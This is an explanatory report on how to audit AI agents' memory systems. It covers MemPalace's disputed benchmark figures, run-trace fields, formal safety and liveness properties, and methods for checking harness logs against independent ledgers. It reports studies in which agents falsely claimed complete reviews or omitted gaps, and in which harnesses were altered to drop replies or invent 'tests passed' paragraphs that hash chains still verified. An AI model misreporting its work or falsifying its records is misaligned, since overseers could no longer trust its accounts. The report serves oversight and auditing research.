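MemPalace's best-known score is 96.6 percent on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long conversation histories. In its note of 7 April, MemPalace credits an outside user with reproducing it. Dey and Viradecha dispute what produced the score, attributing it to ChromaDB and its standard embedding model, the small model that turns text into vectors, working on unedited text. A bare ChromaDB set-up with no wings or rooms gets the same result. When MemPalace used its rooms to adjust the ranking, the score fell to 89.4 percent.

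The launch README had also attributed a 34 percent improvement in retrieval to the palace structure. That figure came from comparing a search of everything with a search restricted to the correct wing and room. Restricting a search by label is a standard feature of such databases. It helps when somebody already knows where the answer is, but if the software has to guess, it can search the wrong room and miss the right text. That may be why the room-based score is lower, though Dey and Viradecha do not test this.

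The 96.6 percent figure measures retrieval by recall at 5, the share of questions for which at least one of the top five results comes from a conversation session that contains the answer. This is lenient because a question that needs two sessions counts as a success when the search finds only one. It also does not measure whether a model would then answer correctly. MemPalace had placed the figure in the same column as other products' answer accuracy in its public tables. The developers withdrew the comparison on 14 April after a community audit, and observed that a system could have perfect recall and answer only 40 percent of questions correctly.

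Dey and Viradecha put MemPalace's own answer accuracy at about 67.2 percent. If both figures describe the same questions and the same retrieval, at most 3.4 percent of the questions failed because retrieval found no relevant session, while 32.8 percent had wrong answers. At least

32.8 − 3.4 = 29.4 percent

of the questions therefore went wrong even though retrieval had counted as a success. For a buyer, that is the more informative number.

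Dey and Viradecha's reading of the code is more useful than their own comparison of products, which has a similar weakness. They label every score in the comparison as recall at 5, including about 85 percent for Zep, a rival of MemPalace. MemPalace had removed that figure from its tables because it had no published source and did not match the measures that Zep publishes.

MemPalace's developers also withdrew two perfect scores. They had raised one LongMemEval result from 99.4 to 100 percent by examining the last three wrong answers and adjusting the method to them, so the perfect score shows little about how the method handles new questions. Without a language model to reorder the results, the method scored 98.4 percent on 450 questions that they had not used for tuning. The other perfect score came from LoCoMo, a benchmark whose conversations have between 19 and 32 sessions. The software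 retrieved up to 50 sessions at a time, so it returned the whole conversation to the model and would have had perfect recall even with a random ranking. When limited to ten sessions, MemPalace's plain search scored 60.3 percent.

An outside developer working on another memory project had raised many of these points in a GitHub issue. Dey and Viradecha count six such points, including the one about the contradiction detector, and report that the maintainers accepted them all. The project's developers retracted the claim of a 34 percent improvement on 7 April, but a week later the audit still found it in several places. An auditor who extracts commitments from the README alone would miss retracted claims that remain elsewhere.

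*Inside the MemPalace*, by the advertising group WPP, tested the palace structure by running the system rather than reading its code. A WPP data scientist loaded documents from HotPotQA, a set of questions with known supporting passages, and counted how often the right sentences appeared in the top five results. MemPalace scored 83.8 percent with its default settings, and a plain search with the same embedding model scored 84.8 percent. WPP gives neither the number of questions nor a margin of error, so the one-point gap does not establish that the plain search is better, but the result is evidence against a large benefit from the structure at default settings.

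WPP goes too far in concluding that the published 96.6 percent did not hold up. That score came from a different benchmark, which only required finding the right session. The documents may also suit the product badly, because it files information by people and projects, and the passages are unrelated.

#### A fault in the verbatim claim

MemPalace's main claim is that it stores conversations word for word, and Dey and Viradecha give it five stars out of five for fidelity because of this. But the MemPalace changelog for version 3.2.0, dated three days after the version they analysed, lists a fix for a fault that silently cut off an AI's responses at eight lines when the software imported conversations. The version they analysed therefore probably had this fault, which would have undermined the word-for-word claim. None of the public corrections of 7 and 14 April mentions that claim.

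The benchmark may not have exposed the cut either. *Appendix D* distinguishes the benchmark scripts' code path from the product's default path. If the scripts loaded their text without the faulty import step, the missing lines could not have lowered the score. An auditor using a benchmark as evidence of how the product stores memory has to confirm that the benchmark and the product use the same functions.

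By late April the developers had given each retrieval method its own row in the README, added instructions for reproducing the results, and explicitly declined to compare MemPalace with its rivals on different measures. They had also added 42 automated tests to stop outdated statements from returning to the README. But in June the repository description still called MemPalace "the best-benchmarked open-source AI memory system". This claim can't be checked without a definition of "best-benchmarked", which could mean highest-scoring or most thoroughly tested.

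### Where code reading runs out

Source code is most informative when the behaviour is deterministic. MemPalace saves text without calling a language model, so a reader could find the eight-line cut by reading the code. Many other memory subsystems ask a model to extract facts or judge conflicts, and their code determines the prompt but not the output. Suppose the payments agent sends two entries to a model with the instruction "Reply CONFLICT if these disagree", and quarantines the new entry if the reply is exactly that word. An auditor can confirm the instruction, the comparison and the quarantine, but can't tell from the repository whether the model will notice the disagreement. Even if it does, it might reply "Conflict.", and the comparison would fail. The behaviour can also change without a new commit if a provider changes the model behind a product name.

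Retrieval can also depend on a model's behavior. MemPalace's server sends the agent a directive to search its memory before claiming not to know something. Dey and Viradecha count this among the project's real innovations and assert that it improves retrieval. The directive is in the code, but checking whether a given model obeys it requires run traces.

Mathematics also limits what code can show. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. To apply the argument to memory, suppose an agent runs some program P and then saves one entry without checking it. The agent skips a check if and only if P finishes. A procedure that could always determine whether an agent skips a check could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936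 to be impossible.

Rice's theorem concerns programs in general, so it doesn't prevent an auditor from settling a particular case. If an analysis includes every call that could occur and finds no route to `find_contradiction`, the function cannot run. Finding a route doesn't prove that the function can run, because the route may depend on conditions that no input satisfies. Developers can make an auditor's work much easier by sending all writes through one function that saves only after running the check.

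The repository may also differ from the deployed product. A user who installs MemPalace can compare the installed files with the published ones, but a company that hosts its own agent can run a private version, switch on features for only some customers, or load prompts from a database outside the repository. Outsiders then need evidence of which build is running, preferably from someone other than the developer.

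Even the right code shows only what the software does now, and the store may still hold entries that older versions wrote. Fixing the eight-line cut did not by itself restore the missing lines. MemPalace 3.3.0 added a version marker that makes the software rebuild outdated drawers, but a rebuild needs the original conversation. Claude Code, a coding agent whose sessions MemPalace can store, keeps those sessions for only 30 days by default, and MemPalace was warning its users about this by June.

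A change in other software can also disable a memory system whose own code has not changed. According to the notes for MemPalace version 3.3.3, the system had been silently failing to save conversation transcripts in production, a problem the notes link to a faulty Claude Code update. During that time, anyone reading MemPalace's repository would have seen a complete save routine.

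## What can run traces show?

How much a run trace can show depends on which fields the harness recorded and on the form of the claim. For example, when MemPalace was silently failing to save transcripts, a log of its writes could have revealed the fault by showing conversations that ended without a write.

### Following an entry from source to action

An auditor needs eight kinds of field to follow a memory entry from its source to an action: the entry's identifier and version, the exact passage it came from, its writer, the time, any merge or removal from the store, the retrieval query with the rank of each result, the exact text injected, and the action that followed.

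The invented trace below contains all eight. On 3 March, an engineer tells the payments agent in message 880, "Payments has moved from MySQL to PostgreSQL in staging; production follows in April." On 20 March, a developer asks for a script to refund customers in production, where payments still uses MySQL.

```text
1   3 Mar 10:14  WRITE     m41 v1 "Payments uses PostgreSQL in staging"
                           writer: extractor
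                           source: message 880, characters 1-54
2   9 Mar 02:00  MERGE     m57 v1 "Payments and orders use PostgreSQL"
                           writer: consolidator
                           inputs: m41 v1, m38 v2
3   9 Mar 02:00  EVICT     m41 v1, m38 v2
                           writer: consolidator
4  20 Mar 15:31  RETRIEVE  query: "refund customers payments production"
                           rank 1: m57 v1
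                           rank 2: m12 v4 "Payments uses MySQL in production"
5  20 Mar 15:31  INJECT    model call 3302
                           text: "Payments and orders use PostgreSQL"
6  20 Mar 15:32  ACT       model call 3302
                           wrote refund.py, which connects to PostgreSQL
```

The script connects to the wrong kind of database, and the trace shows two faults. In step 2, the merge dropped "in staging". In step 4, the search found the correct entry, m12, but step 5 shows that the harness never passed it to the model. If the trace lacked one of the eight fields, the auditor would lose part of this explanation.

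| Missing field | Question the auditor can no longer answer |
|---|---|
| Entry identifier and version | Did the agent retrieve the text that m57 holds today, or an earlier one? |
| Source passage | Does the message justify the entry, and what did the extractor leave out? |
| Writer | Did a person state this, or did the software infer it? |
| Time | Did the entry exist before the script, and how old was it? |
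| Merge or eviction event | Where did "in staging" disappear, and why did the search not return m41? |
| Retrieval query and rank | Did the search find the MySQL entry or miss it? |
| Exact injected text | Did the model receive the MySQL entry? |
| Resulting action | Did the agent do anything that the entry could have affected? |

If the harness did not log the injected text, an auditor may be able to rebuild it from the retrieved entries and the harness's code. But this requires the exact harness version and settings that ran on 20 March. An auditor who overlooked a length limit would wrongly conclude that both entries had reached the model.

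Even the full trace doesn't show that m57 caused the mistake. As with any causal claim, that would take an intervention.

An entry can have a complete history and still lack support. *From Agent Traces to Trust* therefore represents a run as two graphs. The first links everything in the run, including messages, entries, tool calls and actions. The second keeps only the links for support, contradiction, invalidation or the derivation of content, and leaves out those for cause or sequence. If content flowed from a piece of evidence to a claim but nobody recorded whether the evidence supports the claim, the second graph has a "candidate" link, a possible contribution that someone still has to check.

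In the payments trace, m41 was derived from message 880, and m57 was derived from m41. A person who compared the texts would find that the message supports m41 but not m57, since according to the message, production had not yet moved. The survey calls derivation without support an "attributable hallucination". Such an entry is unjustified even though the auditor can identify exactly where it came from.

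### Stored entries and delivered text

The entry that the payments agent retrieved but never passed to the model shows that what a system stores can differ from what the model receives. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) studies working memory in coding agents, meaning the instructions, files, tool outputs and model-written notes that an agent carries through one task. It recommends reporting four things separately: what the system stores, what the model receives, how much extra work the memory management takes, and how the task turns out.

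A comparison of six ways to manage working memory on real software issues shows why the second measurement is needed. Five of the methods had the same cap on text for each task. The researchers counted two methods as matched on a task if the typical amount of managed text in one was at most 10 percent larger than in the other. Of the ten pairs of capped methods, none matched on all eight tasks that every method completed. A developer who claims that its memory beats a rival's "at the same budget" may be comparing agents that read different amounts of text, which a log of the store or the budget setting would not reveal.

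Methods with the same cap can also do different amounts of work to manage memory. A method that ranked items by recency, relevance and importance made 285 extra model calls over the eight tasks to rate importance. On every task it took longer than a rule that kept the newest items, by 67 seconds on average. Some of the extra time came from the agents taking different steps, so the ratings may not account for all of it.

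The outcome measure was weaker. The researchers had no valid test of whether the agents in this comparison had repaired the software, so they counted repeated tool calls. But an agent may be right to repeat a call, for example to rerun a test after an edit. An earlier experiment compared a method that compressed different kinds of items differently with a rule that evicted the oldest items first. On the 15 tasks used to develop the method, agents using it made 1.6 fewer repeated calls per task. On eight new tasks the difference shrank to 0.5, and the results differed on only two of the eight, which is too little evidence to tell whether the advantage was real.

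*Measure Before You Manage* also found two fields with misleading names. In one saved run, the agent read a source file that had not changed, but the software recorded a new version and marked five tool outputs as out of date. Comparing hashes of the file exposed the error. The software also updated an item's access time whenever it automatically included the item in the prompt, so a recent access time does not show that the agent needed the item. Before relying on any field, an auditor should find the line of code that writes it.

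### What existing systems record

Developers can choose their own trace formats, which makes it hard to compare agents. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for records of running software, has conventions for generative AI that include names for the agent's identifier, its version and the conversation a record belongs to. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, these conventions are now in a separate repository and the old page is no longer maintained.

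OpenTelemetry's new GenAI conventions cover memory operations as well as model calls, retrieval and tool use. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they were labelled "Development" in their repository and had no official release by 21 August. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, whose product exports records of such operations, and OpenTelemetry's notice does not give a release status, so an auditor should check the repository for the current one. The conventions only standardise names, and a harness records a memory operation only if its developers have added the code to do so.

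The default settings matter more to an auditor than the release status. Wang reports that the record for a model call's full inputs and outputs is optional, because prompts often contain private data. A trace could therefore follow the conventions and show that call 3302 happened, its duration and its token count, without containing the injected text. The auditor would know that the payments agent ran a search and called a model, but not whether the model saw the MySQL entry. A customer who wants an audit later has to turn on content recording beforehand, or at least have the harness store a hash of the injected text, so that an auditor can check a suspected text against it.

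Research on memory has paid less attention to these records than to storage and search. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on information from earlier interactions. They found more work on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it, recovering from errors or discarding it. They call validation "the missing gate" and describe rollback, the ability to undo an entry and its consequences, as the rarest capability. Researchers study how to revise an entry, but not how the revision should spread to entries derived from it. Deletion tends to change what a search returns without erasing the content.

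These gaps help explain why stale entries survive. Ding and colleagues note that an old entry can override a fresh observation because nothing marks it as expired, and that an agent can use a months-old summary because it ranks higher in the search. In the payments trace, m57 ranked first although m12 was accurate. If a trace records rank and time, an auditor can at least see this happen.

Provenance has similar gaps. *From Agent Traces to Trust* reviewed 71 works, including 26 benchmarks and datasets, and found no benchmark that tests the complete chain from source to outcome. It also found few reports of traces that would reveal later tampering. The review started from fifteen chosen works and followed citations, so it may have missed a suitable benchmark, and nobody outside the team repeated its classification. Still, a developer's high score on one of these benchmarks is unlikely to show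 that an auditor could trace an entry from source to outcome.

Contradictions are also a problem in practice. *MemoSync* reports interviews with 12 developers who regularly use coding agents. Eleven could not confirm which rules in their configuration files the agent followed, especially where entries conflicted. As projects went on, entries became outdated, duplicated or contradictory, and nothing alerted the developers. One developer opened his agent's memory list and found more than a thousand lines. All 12 wanted the agent to point out outdated or conflicting entries. The sample is small and consists of heavy users, but heavy users are the most likely to have noticed a working contradiction check.

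### What a finite trace can settle

Even a trace with every field is finite, while many claims about memory concern all future runs. In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave exact definitions of two kinds of claim. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it.

A safety property says that something bad never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning a such that

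for every continuation b, the run ab violates P.

A run trace can disprove the claim that a deleted fact is never retrieved, for example by showing a deletion on 9 March and a retrieval of the same fact on 20 March. But no number of correct retrievals can prove the claim for all future runs. That requires an argument about the code, such as a demonstration that deletion removes the only copy.

The wording of the claim matters because it can be about a memory entry or about the fact stored in it. If the engineer had asked the agent on 10 March to forget message 880, a trace could show that the agent never retrieved m41 again but did retrieve m57. Without the merge event, an auditor could confirm the claim about the entry and miss that the claim about the fact was violated.

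A liveness property says that something good eventually happens. P is a liveness property if, for every finite beginning a,

there is some continuation b for which the run ab satisfies P.

"Every contradiction is eventually resolved" is a liveness property. No finite trace can refute it, because the agent might still resolve a contradiction tomorrow even if it has been open for a year. A buyer should therefore be wary of such a promise. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property. If the agent must resolve each contradiction within 24 hours, a trace that shows one still open after 25 hours refutes the claim.

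For the same reason, the worksheet for the payments agent gave the software one minute to flag a contradiction. The deadline also affects which logs the auditor needs. If two entries first conflict 30 seconds before midnight on 30 June, the minute ends in July, so the log has to continue past the end of the audited month.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. An auditor can use this to divide a claim such as "the memory holds each new entry in quarantine until it has verified it". The safety part is that no entry leaves quarantine unverified, which a useless memory could satisfy by quarantining everything forever. The liveness part is that verification eventually takes place.

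Ding and colleagues propose five rules that an agent's stored information should always obey, and run traces can reveal violations of two of them. One is that each step preserves provenance, which a merge event with no recorded inputs would violate. The other is that deletion spreads to derived entries. This rule needs a deadline, because otherwise a developer could answer any counterexample by saying the deletion is still spreading.

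Some claims are about how runs compare with each other. Suppose that Ana and Tom use the same agent, and its developer says that one user's data never affects another's answers. A trace of Tom's session shows what he received, but not what he would have received if Ana had stored something else. Michael Clarkson and Schneider, in *Hyperproperties* (2010), call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. With T as the set of possible runs, the requirement here is that

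for all runs t and u in T, if Tom's inputs are the same in t and u, then Tom's outputs are the same in t and u.

If a program always gives the same output for the same input, two runs are enough to refute the claim that Ana's data does not affect Tom's answers. The auditor sends identical requests as Tom in both runs and changes only Ana's data. A language model's answers usually vary from run to run, so the auditor has to repeat both versions many times and compare how often each answer appears. If the agent recommended PostgreSQL to Tom in 30 of 100 runs with Ana's entries in the store and in 5 of 100 without them, chance alone would be unlikely to produce that difference. Clarkson and Schneider also treat averages over all runs as hyperproperties, so a single trace cannot confirm or refute an advertised accuracy rate.

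A developer could instead claim that no text derived from Ana's entries ever appears in a model call made for Tom. This claim is easier to check. It is a safety property, so a single trace that records the exact injected text can refute it. It is stricter in one respect, because it rules out text that appears in Tom's model call without changing his answer. But it guarantees that Ana's data has no effect only if there is no other route, such as search rankings that the software adjusts using all customers' activity.

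### Why an agent's own account is not a trace

Developers who cannot see what an agent has retrieved often ask it. In the *MemoSync* interviews, seven of the 12 developers had checked their agents' memory by asking the agents to repeat it. The answer is weak evidence because a language model can write "I checked my memory and found no conflicts" whether or not any search took place, so finding that sentence in a trace proves only that the model wrote it. A logged tool call is stronger evidence because the harness normally records it when the call happens, although such logs can also be incomplete or false.

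Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues measured how far agents' accounts of their own work differ from the record in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They gave agents five file-review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The files for each task fitted within every model's context limit, and the researchers did not break any tools or hide any files. They logged every tool call and compared the log with the agent's final report.

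The test was lenient, counting a file as read if a tool result contained even one line found in no other file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, received the list of unread files and judged whether the report described the review as complete, disclosed the gap or did not mention it.

Twelve models produced 1,140 runs, and in 67.9 percent of them the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8 percent of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete; in 27.5 percent it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6 percent it admitted it. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading, through either a false claim or an omission, ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

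The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of them, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8 percent, so the false claims did not themselves make the reviews worse. But they did deprive the user of the warning a more honest report would have given.

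Using several agents did not solve the problem. In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited delegation to subagents. Requiring it increased the share of runs in which agents read at least part of every file, but 83 to 100 percent of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

These rates come from five tasks that Smyth and colleagues made demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates would probably be lower in everyday use. The tasks also involved reading files, and agents may describe their use of memory more or less accurately than they describe their file reading. Still, the result shows that an auditor should not treat "I consulted my memory" as a record of a retrieval, and should look instead for the retrieval event and the injected text.

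*MemoSync* applies this distinction to individual memory entries. While the agent works, it cites the entries it says it is using. Afterwards, a separate branch of the conversation reviews the whole exchange against every injected entry, so it can catch violations of entries the agent never cited. The tool marks a label as "self-reported" if it rests on the agent's citations and "audit-found" if it comes from the review.

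A citation can also be misleading. In the tool's demonstration, the agent cites a rule that the server must recompute order totals from stored prices. In the same sentence, it writes it is reading the total from the customer's request, which the rule forbids. Someone who counted citations would conclude that the agent had used the rule.

An audit-found label is better evidence than a citation, but the review runs on the same underlying agent software and starts from the same conversation, so it may repeat the agent's misunderstanding of a rule. In the tool's user study, 132 people built web applications with *MemoSync* or one of two simpler memory systems. The content of the stored entries matched what participants wanted 88 percent of the time with *MemoSync*, 78 percent with a memory that the agent managed automatically, and 66 percent with shared text files. These figures describe what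 the agents stored, not whether the agents followed it, so they do not settle how accurate the labels are.

To measure whether the entries took effect, the researchers had a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check whether the finished code carried out each entry that a participant had wanted. Two researchers also labelled a random sample of 200 entries, and the model agreed with their final labels on 97.5 percent of them. This check does not depend on anything the agent wrote about its own work but, like a trace, it can't show that the agent wrote the code that way because of the entry.

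## Can the traces themselves be trusted?

A logged tool call is better evidence than an agent's description of its own work, but in most agents the harness writes the log. If the harness leaves out a memory write, or records a check that it never made, an auditor who has only that log may be unable to tell. Developers often respond by offering "tamper-proof" logs, which protect entries from later changes but don't ensure that the harness recorded every event.

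### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was written. It is complete if it contains every event it should cover. A log can have either property without the other.

A hash chain protects integrity. Each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. With H as the hash function,

log entry k = event k, together with H(log entry k − 1).

Suppose somebody edits the second of five log entries so that m41 reads "Payments uses PostgreSQL" and no longer mentions staging. The third entry still contains the hash of the original second entry, so an auditor who recomputes the hash from the edited entry will find a mismatch.

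*Bounded Loops* (2026), a work on limits and checks for agent harnesses, points out two weaknesses. The final entry's hash isn't stored in a later entry, so someone can change the final entry, which usually contains the run's verdict, without breaking the chain. The hashes also don't depend on a secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute them all. The remedy is to give the latest hash to a party outside the harness. A copy in the operator's own terminal offers weak protection, but a copy countersigned by a service that the run cannot reach is much better.

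A digital signature is made with a secret key, so someone without the key can't alter a signed log unnoticed. But a harness that holds the key can edit the log and sign it again.

Even with these weaknesses fixed, a hash chain or signature covers only what the harness wrote down. In one part of Zhao's constructed email case, the agent's log is chained and signed, and it passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, and only the mail gateway's log reveals a fourth from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, its log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao therefore leaves the verdict on that email unresolved until another record shows who sent it.

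### What it takes to support a claim

Zhao derives two corollaries from this. Both make the same assumptions as the earlier proofs, including that the audited party can't alter the independent records and that it may omit actions from its own log but never invents them. A decision rule is sound if it never gives a false verdict.

By the coverage corollary, a sound rule never returns "supported" if, whatever happened, one more action could have violated the policy without changing any independent record that the rule reads. Adding such an action to a history in which the claim is true makes the claim false. If the audited party leaves the action out of its log, the records are identical in both histories, so the same-records lemma rules out "supported".

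According to the integrity corollary, signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the party's log make no difference if the same gap exists. The party never submitted an entry for the omitted action, so its signatures still verify and the checkpoint still matches.

An auditor needs an independent record, but it may not be enough. As with the worksheet's database log, the auditor still has to rule out another store that the record does not cover.

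The assumption that the audited party never invents actions is generous, since a faulty or dishonest harness could log a check that never ran. Without this assumption, claims are no easier to support, because the auditor only has more possible histories to rule out. Contradictions based on the party's own log do become weaker, although a developer has little reason to invent a violation.

### What harnesses actually record

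*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. None had one. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept only a log that the software itself wrote.

A language model did the reading and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave the last one partial credit. People rechecked a sample of the first model's verdicts and agreed with 26 of 33, just short of the researchers' 80 percent minimum. That sample did not include the verdicts on records that outsiders can check, so no person has independently confirmed the finding. The finding also covers only software with public source code, which excludes Claude Code, and four of the sixteen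 projects were nearly dormant.

The researchers then ran five of these harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) on fourteen coding tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. They ran each harness twice on each task with Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs. They repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4, and ran three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5 for another 84 runs.

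In a separate test, they added a hash chain over aider's own record and modified aider to falsify that record during the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph, which the model never produced, claiming that the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. The integrity corollary would lead us to expect this for the omissions. Zhao's model doesn't cover the fabrications, but they passed for the same reason, which is that the chain protects whatever the harness writes.

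Records can also be incomplete when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, or includes an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, the harness rejects the reply, notifies the model and requests another. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection in its record. When the unmodified harness ran with GPT-5.5, the records of 19 of 28 runs were missing tool calls. In total, 37 of the 412 calls the model sent (9 percent) were missing.

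The records left out some of what the model tried to do, but no completed actions, because the refused calls never ran. If a model asked in one reply to search its memory and correct an entry, and the harness refused both calls, a reader of the record might conclude that the model never attempted the correction.

Faults like this were uncommon outside the SWE-agent harness. The researchers found 33 misleading records among the 365 they had not altered, and nearly all came from SWE-agent. But nothing in a misleading record distinguishes it from a good one.

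### Whether a careful reader would notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could spot a false record by reading it closely. They took 115 records from the Claude Sonnet 5 runs and altered a copy of each by removing, changing or adding one item. They gave the originals and the altered copies to three models in separate sessions and asked whether each record had been altered. Twenty people also read them. Three people judged each copy, and the majority decided.

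| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

If 100 of 1,000 records were false, Claude Sonnet 5 would, at these rates, flag about 49 of them and 47 of the other 900, so about half of its flags would be right. Gemini would flag 85 of the false records but also about 375 of the others, so fewer than one in five of its flags would be right.

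These rates apply to careful alterations, and clumsier ones would be easier to notice. The researchers revised their alteration script five times, until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick the altered copy when shown both versions side by side. DeepSeek V4 Pro still picked it 61 percent of the time, slightly better than chance, so a few signs of the editing remained.

Omissions are especially hard to detect. When the researchers showed two of the models the falsified aider records and asked directly whether each was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected all 14 that contained the invented paragraph. That paragraph mentioned a test run, but the record showed no output from it, which gave the model a reason for suspicion. Claude Sonnet 5 also rejected 7 of the 14 records with missing replies, but it rejected 5 of 13 honest records too. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 8 of the 14 records with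 missing replies and 11 of 14 honest ones.

The models were much better at identifying what had gone wrong in the code. From the unaltered records they correctly named the fault in 74 to 91 percent of runs, compared with 17 percent or less from the final code alone. A good explanation could give an auditor false confidence, because the model may be repeating the harness's account of the run. The models also overestimated how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. Claude Sonnet 5 put the share at 87 percent of the passages it cited, but a mechanical check found 69 percent. For Gemini the figures were 96 and 41 percent.

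### Adding a second writer

A better way to check a record is to compare it with one that the harness did not write. Every harness has to send text to a model, and it has to start programs or change files to get anything done. Dai and colleagues placed a separate recorder at both points.

All traffic at the model boundary passes through a proxy, a relay program that logs each request from the harness and each reply from the model. A monitor at the environment boundary logs each program the harness starts, the program's exit code (which indicates success or failure), and each file that changes. Both write to a ledger outside the harness. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps its latest hash. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers also confined the harness to a network whose only exit was the proxy, and gave the harness no access to the monitor's part of the ledger.

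A program then splits the harness's record into units, such as one reply, one tool call's arguments or one tool result. With R as the units in the record and L as the units in the ledger, it makes two comparisons:

possible omissions = L \ R, possible fabrications = R \ L.

Dai and colleagues call the search for omissions the query and the search for fabrications the reverse check. The reverse check also catches a rewritten unit, because the new wording has no match in the ledger. A harness legitimately writes some text that never reaches the model, so the program needs a list of exemptions. A badly chosen list could hide real fabrications.

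The two checks found every omission and every invented paragraph in the 28 falsified aider runs. The harder tests used one unfamiliar record at a time, as an auditor would.

| Records tested | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out records from the DeepSeek V4 runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand; 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
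| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The held-out false-alarm rate of 1 in 115 is weak evidence of how the reverse check would do on new records, because the researchers widened an exemption after seeing the alarms. With only the three kinds of exemption they had chosen before reading the held-out records, the check flagged 37 of the 115 clean ones. Most of these alarms occurred because the last tool result of a run often never goes back to the model, so the model side of the ledger has no copy of it. The researchers had exempted such results for one harness and later extended the exemption to two more, which is a reasonable change.

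The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence because the researchers fixed all the exemptions in advance. The rules flagged all 199 clean records when the researchers compared each one with the ledger of a different task, so they were not too lenient to flag anything. Still, zero alarms in 84 records doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If the records were independent, a true rate of 3.5 percent would produce no alarms about 5 percent of the time. The uncertainty is somewhat larger because the records come from three harnesses on the same fourteen tasks.

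The query flagged 15 of those 84 clean records, but these were real omissions by SWE-agent. It missed lost tool calls in four other records, so it found 15 of the 19 records with naturally occurring faults. That is a lower rate than the 29 of 30 it found when the researchers made the omissions themselves. Dai and colleagues also tested the checks against a deliberate adversary and repaired a weakness that the test exposed.

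### What a second writer can miss

A harness can also give the model the same false information that it writes in its record, so the log of model traffic agrees with the record. Dai and colleagues built such a case by changing failed test results into passes before either the model or the record received them. The failures could still be detected at the environment boundary, because the test program had reported them through its exit code. A check of those codes caught the false results in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change, and raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

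Comparing the ledger by program worked better than giving it to a reader. In two of the runs with false test results, the code was still broken at the end. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported this from the harness's record alone, but answered "fixed" in both cases when it also had the ledger, which contained the false pass.

A harness could still change details of the last tool result other than the exit code unnoticed, because the ledger holds the program's exit code but not its output. The reverse check also skips prompts that the harness writes, because no second writer observes where they come from.

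Another concern is that the operator, who runs the sandbox and the ledger, could rewrite the ledger if they have full control of the database. The best protection is a copy that somebody else holds. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs in the main test, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls, and each matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 72 and 74 percent of calls. Those copies all matched, but no record outside the operator's control confirms the rest.

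The overhead is modest. The proxy added about a millisecond per call, and the ledger took up 2.8 times as much space as the records. The ledger's size is mostly due to two harnesses that rewrite their whole file at every step, since the researchers kept each version. But all the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes. An agent that runs for months and rewrites its memory every night would be a harder test.

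### Applying this to memory

The analysis below applies Dai and colleagues' method to the invented payments agent, although they did not study memory subsystems. The customer's platform team runs the memory database and a separate company provides the model, so each can act as a second writer for part of the trace.

| Step in the trace | Possible second writer | What still rests on the harness's word |
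|---|---|---|
| Extracting m41 from message 880 | Model provider, which received the message and returned the entry | Whether the message was what the engineer wrote |
| Writing m41, merging it into m57, evicting it | Database | Which part of the software made each change |
| Searching for entries about refunds | Database, if it performs the search | The query and ranking, if the harness performs the search itself |
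| Injecting m57 into model call 3302 | Model provider | Which stored entry the text came from |
| Writing `refund.py` | Monitor on the customer's server | Why the agent wrote it that way |

Suppose the harness's log shows both m57 and the correct entry about MySQL in call 3302, but the provider's copy of the prompt contains only m57. The log is then wrong on that point, and the developer can no longer blame the model for ignoring the correct entry. Now suppose consolidation wrote m57 without logging it. The database's log would show a write that is missing from the harness's log. An auditor who compared only the prompts would miss that write at least until the agent next retrieved m57.

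Each of these records is useful only if it is independent. If the same company sells the agent and runs the model, its copies of the prompts are not an independent record. The harness must be able to change and delete memory entries, so the platform team should keep the database's log where the harness's account can't edit it. If the memory is a folder of text files, the operating system's record of file changes can be used instead of a database log.

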